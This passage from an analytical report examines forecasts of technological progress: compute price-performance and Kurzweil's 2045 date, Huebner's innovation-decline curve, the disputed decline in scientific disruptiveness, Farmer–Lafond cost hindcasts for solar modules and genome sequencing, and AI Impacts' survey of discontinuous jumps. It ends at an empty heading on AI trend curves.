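To account for the more recent switch from CPUs to GPUs, Coyle and Hampton combined the two kinds of chip in an index. If the share of GPUs grew by 30% a year and reached half of all computing by 2022, price-performance improved between 2015 and 2022 at a rate of tenfold every 12 years. With slower adoption, the rate was tenfold every 54 years. Even with the faster adoption, price-performance improved less than half as fast as in the early 2000s.

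Epoch AI's GPU data are also much closer to the lower of the two forecasts for 2030. Seven years of progress would bring a tenfold gain at the 2006 to 2015 rate, but only a 3.7-fold gain (2.2 to 6.2) at the 2015 to 2022 rate. A 1,000-fold gain in the same period would need about five times as many orders of magnitude per year as the later rate.

Commenters on the post mostly pointed to physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The author replied that prices can fall even if chips don't get faster, because manufacturers become more efficient. This is true, but cheaper manufacturing would have to provide most of a 1,000-fold gain within seven years, and the post gives no evidence that it can.

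Moravec seems to have become more cautious. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* reports that by 2009 he expected human-level hardware to take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for a slowdown from that date, and Nordhaus's figures for the 1990s don't show one. Later data do show a slowdown, but mostly from the mid-2000s onwards. Around 2004, engineers could no longer shrink transistors without raising the power used per unit of chip area, and clock speeds stalled.

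### How to count a modern chip

The most recent points on a price-performance chart are uncertain even though chip speeds and prices are easy to look up, because a single chip can have several speeds. AI programs often use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and recent chips have special circuits that multiply grids of such numbers very quickly. Some manufacturers also quote "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero.

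The next table uses prices from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* and speeds from the post and its comments. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second.

| Chip | What the speed counts | Teraflops | Price | Operations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 | General 32-bit arithmetic | 21.5 | $270 | 8.0 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | General 32-bit arithmetic | 83 | $1,600 | 5.2 × 10¹³ |
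| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit grids | 661 | $1,600 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit grids, sparse | 1,321 | $1,600 | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nvidia H100 | General 32-bit arithmetic | 67 | $30,603 | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit grids, sparse | 3,958 | $30,603 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

The RTX 4090 is 16 times better value when measured by its sparse 8-bit speed than by its 32-bit speed, and the H100 is 59 times better. At the rate GPU value has improved since 2015, a factor of 16 is about fifteen years of progress. The post's table labelled the RTX 4090 and the RX 7600 as 8-bit but gave their 32-bit speeds, then compared them with the H100's sparse 8-bit speed. It therefore ranked the H100 as the best value, but when both Nvidia chips are measured the same way, the RTX 4090 is over six times better value than the H100.

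Whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 32-bit one depends on the use. For an AI system that works equally well with 8-bit numbers, the gain from switching to them is real. But engineers can't repeat this kind of gain many times, because a number can't have fewer than one bit. A trend that counts 32-bit operations at first and 8-bit operations later includes the one-time gain from the switch in its growth rate.

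The older formulas, Moravec's and Knight's, were not designed for chips like the RTX 4090, and they differ in how much they mark down short numbers. Moravec's lowers the rating of a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory by only about a fifth when the word length drops from 32 bits to 8. Knight's multiplies by the word length minus seven, so an 8-bit operation counts for one twenty-fifth of a 32-bit one. That reduction would more than cancel the RTX 4090's 16-fold gain.

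Whether an old forecast succeeded can depend on which kind of operation is counted. Nordhaus projected in 2001 that a small machine with the power of a human brain would cost about $2,000 by 2025. He took the brain's power to be one petaflop, or 1,000 teraflops. The RTX 4090 cost less than $2,000 in 2023 and exceeds a petaflop in sparse 8-bit arithmetic, but it reaches only a twelfth of a petaflop in 32-bit arithmetic.

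All of these speeds are theoretical peaks. Real programs run more slowly when a chip has to wait for data from memory, and one commenter argued that only tests on actual workloads matter. Coyle and Hampton's CPU series uses such tests, but their GPU series uses peak speeds, so the difference between the two kinds of chip is uncertain.

Prices are also uncertain. Google rents out its AI chips instead of selling them, so the post uses a purchase price estimated from the hourly rates. Nvidia's prices include an unusually large profit. One commenter thought competition would make its chips ten times cheaper, but another pointed out that this ignored the costs of research, testing and packaging. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia had an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion, so selling the same chips at cost would have roughly halved their price.

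### From the curve to 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He estimated that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and that the world would be spending at least $10¹² a year on computing by 2030. At that price, each year's new computers could perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, which was his estimate for all living human brains combined (about 10¹⁶ for each of roughly ten billion people).

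Kurzweil didn't call this the singularity, because he thought the change would not yet be profound enough. He predicted the singularity for the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's new computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

His forecast therefore requires nine orders of magnitude in about thirteen years, or a doubling every five months. In the fastest decade of Nordhaus's 2001 data, the doubling time was thirteen months. The 2045 date depends on the double exponential, not just on progress continuing at past rates.

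The next table starts from the RX 7600 in 2023, at 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, and applies four constant rates from earlier in this section.

| Rate of improvement | Tenfold gain every | $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ | $1,000 buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's fastest decade, the 1980s | 3.6 years | 2034 | 2067 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber's average, 1940–2014 | 5.2 years | 2039 | 2086 |
| GPUs, 2006–2015 | 7.0 years | 2045 | 2108 |
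| GPUs, 2015–2022 | 12.3 years | 2061 | 2171 |

These dates are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether any of the rates will last. Even at the fastest rate, Kurzweil's threshold would be reached more than twenty years later than he predicted. The date of his first threshold, at which a year's new computers match all human brains, depends less on the rate because that threshold is only three orders of magnitude away from the 2023 graphics card.

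AI Impacts found no clear reason for the second threshold, which assumes that matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not transform society but exceeding them a billion times would. It also noted that Kurzweil compared one year's production of computers with all living brains, when he should have counted all the computers in use. Correcting this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

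Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone isn't enough. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts objected that he never used this trend to estimate a date for the software, so he didn't show that it would be ready when the hardware was.

The choice of threshold affects the projected date far more than errors in the data do. At 5.2 years for each tenfold gain, a threefold error in the 2023 price moves the date by two and a half years, and counting sparse 8-bit operations instead of 32-bit ones on the same chip moves it by about six. Replacing Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity with Moravec's, which is a hundred times lower, moves it by ten. Setting the threshold at a billion times human capacity instead of at parity moves it by 47 years.

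## Counts of innovations and the claim of decline

Modis and Kurzweil used lists of events to argue that change was accelerating. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre in California who did the work independently, used the same kind of list to reach the opposite conclusion. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he calculated that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and that technology had come 85% of the way to its limit.

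### Huebner's bell curve

Huebner took his events from *The History of Science and Technology*, an 8,583-entry chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He used the 7,198 entries since the Dark Ages and divided the number of entries in each year by world population. The resulting rate was highest in the decade around 1845 and fell throughout the twentieth century.

He assumed that innovation per person follows a bell curve, which peaks halfway to the limit of what is economically worth inventing. He let population growth distort the bell, and a least-squares fit to the years from 1453 to 2003 gave

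r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp{−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²}

where r is the number of entries per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. Multiplying r by P gives the number of entries per year, which behaves very differently:

| Year | World population (billions) | Entries per year per billion people, on Huebner's curve | Entries per year, on Huebner's curve |
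|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |

The number of entries per year kept rising for a century after the supposed peak, roughly doubling. Even after 1980, most of the fall in the rate per person came from population growth. If entries had stayed at 41 a year, the rate would still have dropped from 9.2 to 6.4.

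Huebner defined the level of technology as the share of all events, past and future, that have already happened. He used the area under his curve to forecast that technology would reach 90% of its limit in 2018 and 95% in 2038. The curve implies about 8,500 events in all, with about 1,300 left after 2004, or just over thirty years' worth at the 1980 pace. But the area under a bell curve is always finite, so the fit would have produced a limit whether or not one exists. Huebner gave no error range for the limit. He cautioned that the data contain "unknown uncertainties" and that he didn't mean to predict exactly when the rate would reach a given level.

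### Objections to the count

Kurzweil told *New Scientist* that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the lists behind his own milestone charts. Huebner accepted that the choice of events was subjective but thought a list would still be useful if its compilers applied the same criteria throughout.

Bunch and Hellemans probably could not apply the same standard to recent decades as to earlier ones. Nobody knows yet which inventions of the 1990s will matter most, and a book has a limited number of pages. If editors include roughly the same number of entries for each recent decade, the rate per person will fall as population grows, however much people invent. Huebner thought the bias instead raised the recent rate, because recent entries include many small improvements. For example, the chronology has 37 entries for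 space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. These entries do inflate the count, but they also suggest that the editors' standard had changed.

Counts from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* independently support the general shape of Huebner's series. A 2012 comparison by Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between the two, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* This makes it less likely that Bunch and Hellemans made unusual selections, but it can't rule out a bias that historians share.

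Dividing by world population is open to a different objection, since much of the recent growth has been in poor countries, where few people have the means to develop new technology. Huebner anticipated this and also counted patents issued to US residents per head of the US population. That rate peaked in 1916, fell, and rose again in the 1990s. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reported that it had recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. Changes in patent law make the series hard to interpret, but one would not expect a recovery of that size close to a limit.

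Huebner also argued that world population was a cautious choice of denominator. World income per head grew 2.55 times as much as population in the twentieth century, so dividing by income would have produced a steeper decline. The result therefore depends heavily on the denominator, and it is unclear why innovations should keep pace with income.

The futurist John Smart, who believed that technological change was accelerating, offered an explanation for the decline. In a review quoted in the MetaFilter post *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he suggested that "human-initiated innovation" levels off naturally as technology meets people's needs and they turn to personal growth. This wording does not rule out continued innovation by machines. Huebner allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain and that artificial intelligence might raise it. Nova (2005), in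 *A dark age of Innovation?*, places Modis between the two sides because Modis expected a long, slow decline.

### Random bunching in innovation dates

Counts of innovations vary by chance even when nothing about the world has changed. The standard model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at some average rate. If the average is λ events a year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is

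λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

If events follow a Poisson distribution with an average of one a year, 37% of years have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. Over two centuries, about sixteen years would have at least three events, and a historian might look for a cause for each of those years. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the typical chance error is about the square root of the count.

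On Huebner's curve, a decade around 1980 has about 410 entries. The chance error on that count is 5%, too small to explain the fall in his rate. Chance error matters more for the smaller bumps, which Huebner attributed to war and peace. Around 1670, near a peak that he linked to Newton and a period without major wars, the curve gives only about 54 entries a decade, so the chance error is 14%, or more if innovations come in clusters.

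Economists have studied such clusters because of the theory of long waves, which holds that economic growth rises and falls in cycles of about fifty years. Some supporters claimed that bursts of basic innovations, such as those that create whole industries, drive the waves. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reviews the tests of this claim and notes that earlier researchers often used statistics unsuited to counts. They also divided history into periods according to the waves they were looking for, which could make random high and low stretches seem meaningful.

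Compiling the data was difficult too. One widely used list was never meant to be a representative sample and covered inventions more than innovations, which are inventions brought into practical use. Alfred Kleinknecht merged several lists and counted an innovation once for each list that included it, a rather arbitrary measure of importance. In *Breaking the waves*, Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen counted each innovation once and used its earliest date.

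They then fitted Poisson regressions, in which the average rate can change over time:

λ(t) = exp(a + bt + ct²)

If c is zero, the rate grows exponentially. Silverberg and Verspagen also tried a negative binomial model, in which the underlying rate varies at random around the trend, making the variance larger than the mean. With the squared term, this model fitted significantly better than any pure Poisson model. The innovations therefore bunch together more than independent events would, and their trend is more complicated than steady exponential growth. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular period, and a burst of innovations didn't make later innovations more likely. They concluded that researchers who attributed long waves to such clusters had claimed more than the evidence supported.

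In *Cycles in basic innovations* (2005), however, Bert de Groot and Philip Hans Franses fitted repeating waves to annual counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The data cover only about three and a half of the 61-year cycles. If the counts are as unevenly bunched as Silverberg and Verspagen found, a Poisson model could also show waves where there are only random bunches.

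The upward trend is better supported. Silverberg reports that in earlier work with Doris Lehnert, the rate of basic innovations grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list. World population grew by about 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1900 and by 1.3% a year in the twentieth century. If the rate of innovation grew by a steady 0.75% a year throughout, the number of innovations per person each year would rise until 1900 and then fall. Steady growth in innovation can therefore produce a peak close to Huebner's without any limit to technology.

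### The disruptiveness of papers and patents

Citations offer a way to study innovation without relying on a historian's choice of events. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their data covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and their measure was the CD index:

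CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

Each letter is a count of later papers, usually those from the next five years. F is the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The idea is that later papers that cite a disruptive paper don't need to cite the work it built on. The index runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose four later papers cite only a given paper, two cite both it and its references, and four cite only its references. The index is (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2. If the database has lost the paper's reference list, the two that cite both count as citing only the paper, and the four that cite only its references are not counted. The index becomes 6/6 = 1, the highest possible score. Any cited paper recorded without references scores 1.

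A few such records can greatly raise an average. If 100 papers average 0.04 and the database loses the references of five typical papers, the average rises to about 0.09. If record-keeping then improves, the average falls back, and science seems to have become less disruptive.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this had happened. A bug in plotting software had removed all the scores of exactly 1 from the original paper's histograms, but the averages still included them. These scores belonged to 972,161 of the 22.5 million papers in the main dataset, Web of Science, and 142,362 of the 2.9 million patents. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

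The contribution of perfect scores to the averages helps explain the difference. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), a reply to the critics, reports an average score of 0.040 for papers and 0.123 for patents. Perfect scores contribute 0.043 to the average for papers, so the other papers must average about zero. For patents, perfect scores contribute 0.049, and the other patents still average about 0.08.

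Holst's team checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. But the papers came from SciSciNet, a free database the team used in place of Web of Science. Park's team found 48 of the same papers in Web of Science, where 45 had their references recorded correctly, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. The sample of papers therefore shows errors in SciSciNet but not in the 2023 study's data. The patents are stronger evidence for the critics, because both teams used the same patent database.

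Park and colleagues also found that a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could classify were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such items normally cite nothing, and they fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, so the share of records without references could have fallen even if the database had no errors.

The strongest reply from Park's team uses the critics' own regression, which has a separate term for records without references. On the original data, disruptiveness still falls by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Both declines are highly statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with millions of records, so their size matters more. Park's team compares the decline for papers to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which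 scores 0.131. That gap is small on an index where a paper scores 1 if its reference list is lost.

The 2023 paper reported much larger falls, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. About a fifth of that decline remains in the regression. For patents, the original falls were between 0.24 and 0.35, depending on the field, and roughly half remains. The comparison is approximate because the regression also adjusts for other changes in citation habits. But it suggests that the critics are right about most of the original decline for papers, though some of it survives, as Park and colleagues argue.

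The two teams also disagree about a test with shuffled citations, in which every paper keeps its number of references and citations but the links between papers are random. Holst's team found that disruptiveness declines in the shuffled network too, as expected if records without references cause the decline. Park's team answered that shuffling also preserves R, and used a version of the index that leaves R out. With that version, disruptiveness declines in the real network but stays flat in the shuffled one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shuffled score is always close to its maximum of 1 and would stay flat in almost any case.

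Apart from the problem of lost references, the index falls automatically as citations multiply, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. In the earlier example, if the paper had a longer reference list and ten more papers cited something on it, R would rise from 4 to 14 and the index would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found many patent citations missing from the original data, and disruption increased in several fields once they restored them.

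*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, after almost three years of review, with a reply from Park's team the same day. Its title now claims only that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. In a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 other studies that found a decline, some of which don't use citations. Those are the strongest evidence because they don't share the index's problems.

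The teams still disagree about the main dataset, Web of Science, which is not open to the public. Holst's team says it reconstructed the original sample, but Funk told The Economist that the team had done so improperly (*Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*). An independent group with access to Web of Science could check a random sample of papers from each decade against the originals, which would show what share of reference lists is missing and whether it has fallen.

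## Technology cost curves tested by forecasting the past

Researchers can measure how large the errors of trend forecasts usually are by testing the forecasts on past costs of dozens of ordinary products, from transistors to beer. For each product, they pick a past date, extend the cost trend using only earlier data, and compare the forecast with what happened. They repeat this hindcast for many products and dates. World output and the price of computing each have only one history, so researchers can't use them alone to learn how often such forecasts are wrong.

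### The Performance Curve Database

The main collection of technology cost records is the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used 62 series from it, each covering 10 to 39 years, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. The data came from research articles, government reports and market research, and they included every product with at least ten consecutive years of both unit cost and production figures. They write that the data "almost certainly contain significant measurement and estimation errors", which nobody can quantify, and argue that pooling many products makes systematic bias less likely.

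In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with 66 series, mostly from the same database, and analysed 53. They label 39 of these as chemicals, a category that includes metals. The chemical data come largely from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis. The crisis would have been a hard test for the trends because many of these products are made from oil.

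Technologies that stopped improving are probably underrepresented. A product that disappeared within ten years can't meet the entry rule, and people are more likely to compile cost histories for products that became important. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 series that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Their restriction to improving technologies is reasonable, but they applied it using each complete series. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose could therefore be dropped, along with its worst forecasts, even though a forecaster at the time would not have known to exclude it.

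Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on random halves of the data and got similar results. This shows that the findings don't depend on a small group of products, but every half came from the same 53 improving technologies.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy and colleagues compared six rules for how costs fall. In the formulas, t is time, x is cumulative production, q is annual production, and the other letters are constants.

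| Rule | Formula for unit cost | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | B·e^(−at) | Time |
| Wright | B·x^(−w) | Experience |
| Wright, lagged | The same, with last year's x | Experience |
| Goddard | B·q^(−s) | Economies of scale |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | B·x^(−w)·q^(−s) | Experience and scale |
| Nordhaus | B·e^(−at)·x^(−w) | Time and experience |

"Moore's law" here means that cost falls by a constant percentage, which can differ by product. Nagy and colleagues fitted each rule to the data before a given date, forecast the later years, and repeated this for every possible date. Nordhaus's rule fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. They saw this as a sign of overfitting, where extra constants match the noise in the data.

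Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The difference between the two at long horizons was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons, and the rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If production is x = A·e^(gt), then a cost that falls as e^(−at) also falls as x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year while production doubled roughly every three years, so each doubling lowered the cost by about 26%. If production took six years to double, Wright's law would predict a fall of only 5% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. After twenty years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor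 of 2.7.

Later work also found little difference in accuracy between the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate and that both laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still calls them the two best statistical methods for forecasting average global costs, but finds that their forecasts for solar and wind differ once deployment no longer grows exponentially. The database has too few such cases to show which law would then be right, so the hindcasts can't show whether a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

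### The Farmer–Lafond formula

Farmer and Lafond wanted a range for each forecast as well as a central value. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is a random shock with variance K². With an ordinary trend line, costs are expected to return to the line after a bad year, but in a random walk the shock is permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 20%, every later forecast is 20% higher.

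The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. The changes in between cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last readings. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the drift. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with variance K², so their total variance after τ years is τK². This term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift.

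The second term comes from not knowing the drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the error in that average by τ, so its variance grows by a factor of τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the drift contributes more variance than future shocks do.

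The forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes. This multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The factor is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33.

Shocks in neighbouring years also tend to be similar, partly because many of the data are yearly averages. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting each shock carry over into the following year:

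yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

where vₜ is a new independent shock and θ is the share that carries over. With K² still the variance of the yearly changes, the expected squared error becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × {−2θ + [1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²](τ + τ²/m)}

With θ = 0, this is the original formula.

### How well the formula did

For the hindcast, Farmer and Lafond used only five past changes at a time, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the estimated K to pool stable products with volatile ones. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Setting θ to 0.63 removed the discrepancy.

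Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, so the match is not an independent test. The average θ estimated from the individual series was only about 0.25. Still, a single value had to fit the errors at twenty horizons, and the spread of the errors also had the predicted shape. They found little evidence of the extreme shocks that would make the formula's error bars too narrow. Beyond 11 years, however, there were signs that progress was slower than forecast. Restoring the thirteen dropped technologies would probably make this bias worse.

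The long forecasts come from very few products. The lengths of the series show that US milk alone provides a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, and milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules together provide 55%. Only nine series are long enough to test a 20-year forecast this way, and only milk is long enough for a 50-year one. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight doesn't change the overall picture, but equal weighting doesn't make up for the shortage of long series.

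They point out that expert forecasts have their own problems. For decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. But nuclear power is one of the technologies they dropped, so their hindcast doesn't show that extending its trend would have been more accurate.

### Solar modules over 5, 20 and 50 years

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. With independent shocks, the expected squared error after 20 years is 0.15² × (20 + 400/33) = 0.72. The standard error is the square root, 0.85, so two standard errors on a logarithmic scale are a factor of e^1.7, or 5.5, in either direction.

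The next table gives the same calculation for three horizons, in 2013 dollars. The last two columns use θ = 0.63, as Farmer and Lafond did.

| Years ahead | Median price per watt | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks | Prices in the correlated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | Factor of 2.1 either way | Factor of 2.6 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 20 | $0.11 | Factor of 5.5 | Factor of 10 | $0.01 to $1.12 |
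| 50 | $0.006 | Factor of 29 | Factor of 99 | $0.00006 to $0.55 |

Even with a steady 33-year trend, prices could therefore be higher after twenty years than at the start of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Using the solar series' own θ of only 0.05 would narrow the ranges, but they considered estimates from single series too unreliable.

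The 50-year range is the least believable. The model has no minimum cost, and the median of about half a cent per watt might be less than the cost of the glass in a module. The model also assumes a constant drift, which Farmer and Lafond note may hold only over spans of 50 years or less, based on the long computing records.

By late 2024, Chinese modules were selling for about 10 cents per watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The median forecast for 2024 was 27 cents, with a 95% range of 6 cents to $1.28, so the price fell much faster than the median forecast but stayed within the range. The comparison is rough because the 10-cent figure was an export price during a glut, and the original series tracks average prices.

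### What a sequenced genome costs

The best-known cost curve outside computing comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked the cost of DNA sequencing at the centres it funds. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* shows the cost per genome falling from more than $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022. In July 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2026) still had no NHGRI figures for years after 2022.

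NHGRI's $525 figure covers labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the machines, whose price is spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, project management, computer equipment, the development of better methods and most of the analysis, such as assembling the sequence, finding variants and interpreting them. The figure is therefore the cost of producing raw data in bulk, and a hospital that wants a diagnosis must pay for much more.

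NHGRI also calculates the cost per genome instead of recording what particular genomes cost. It multiplies the cost per million bases by 3,000 (for a genome of three billion bases) and by the number of times a machine must read each base. Until October 2007, the centres used the older Sanger method, for which NHGRI assumes six readings. From January 2008, the figures are for newer machines that read shorter fragments, and NHGRI assumes thirty readings for most of these. Because the assumed number of readings rose, the cost per genome fell less than the cost per base between 2001 and 2022, about 180,000-fold compared with about 900,000-fold.

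The task also changed in 2008. The later figures are for sequencing with an existing reference genome as a guide, and NHGRI notes that sequencing a species without one would take more readings.

The cost fell unevenly, which an average rate does not show. In the next table, the January 2008 figure comes from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, and the 2013 figure is calculated from Farmer and Lafond's drift.

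| Period | Cost per genome | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 42% |
| January 2008 to October 2013 | $3 million to $5,000 | 67% |
| October 2013 to May 2022 | $5,000 to $525 | 23% |
| Whole series | $95 million to $525 | 44% |

The first row includes the first few months of the newer machines' use, so progress with the Sanger method alone was slower than 42% a year.

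Farmer and Lafond's sequencing data end in 2013, so later costs are a true test of their formula. They estimated a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83 from twelve yearly changes. These values give a median forecast for 2022 of less than $3 per genome in 2013 dollars. The actual cost was about $420 in the same dollars, roughly 160 times the median. It was still within the 95% range, which extends by a factor of about 6,000 on either side of the median and includes costs three times higher than in 2013. The width of the range correctly reflected how unreliable the trend was, but it also makes the forecast of little use for planning a laboratory.

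Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, and sequencing is an extreme case. K is roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The steepest curves, which people use for the boldest forecasts, therefore tend to need the widest error bars.

### A survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts studied how often technologies leap ahead of their previous trend, as a guide to whether AI might do so. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers collected about ninety suggestions from readers, social media, a paid bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. They then looked for data on related quantities in existing datasets or searched for records themselves.

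The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If a new invention has since raised it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They judged by eye whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and where it began.

According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), 20 of 38 trends had at least one sudden jump of more than ten years' progress. There were 88 such jumps, and 39 of them were of more than a century. But the researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be surprising. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century, including the first great pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear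 weapons. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, they treat their frequencies as a loose upper limit for similar trends.

Many of the other jumps may come from gaps in the data. Cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but records of earlier gins are so poor that steady progress could look the same. The figures for book production are fifty or a hundred years apart. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that a noisy series with one point per century will sometimes be a century ahead of its trend.

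Slow early progress also inflates the size of jumps. According to Grace, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. At that exponential rate, one more metre would count as more than five centuries of progress. When a technology is already improving fast, even a large gain may not count as a jump. If the cost of sequencing had fallen tenfold in a single year, that would have been only four or five years of progress at the rate before 2008, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

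Sparse data can also hide jumps, because the researchers excluded points that had too little history before them. Most of the jumps they found happened after 1800, which Grace says may simply reflect better records. AI Impacts puts the rate of jumps at about 0.02% a year across all the years of all the trends, but warns that this figure depends heavily on how many poorly documented early millennia the count includes.

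These jumps are consistent with the smoother cost curves in the Performance Curve Database. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in features of products, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, which one ambitious customer can push far beyond the usual range. Costs depend on what many producers can do repeatedly. Nuclear weapons put explosive energy per kilogram about 7,000 years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in energy per dollar.

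The choice of curve can remove a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in ship size. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used Royal Navy warships for the trend. But Grace noticed that the warships fitted a hyperbola better, one that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and the jumps in the naval series disappear. The naval data end at about the time of the predicted singularity, and by Grace's account nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for some forty years.

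## Trend curves for AI systems

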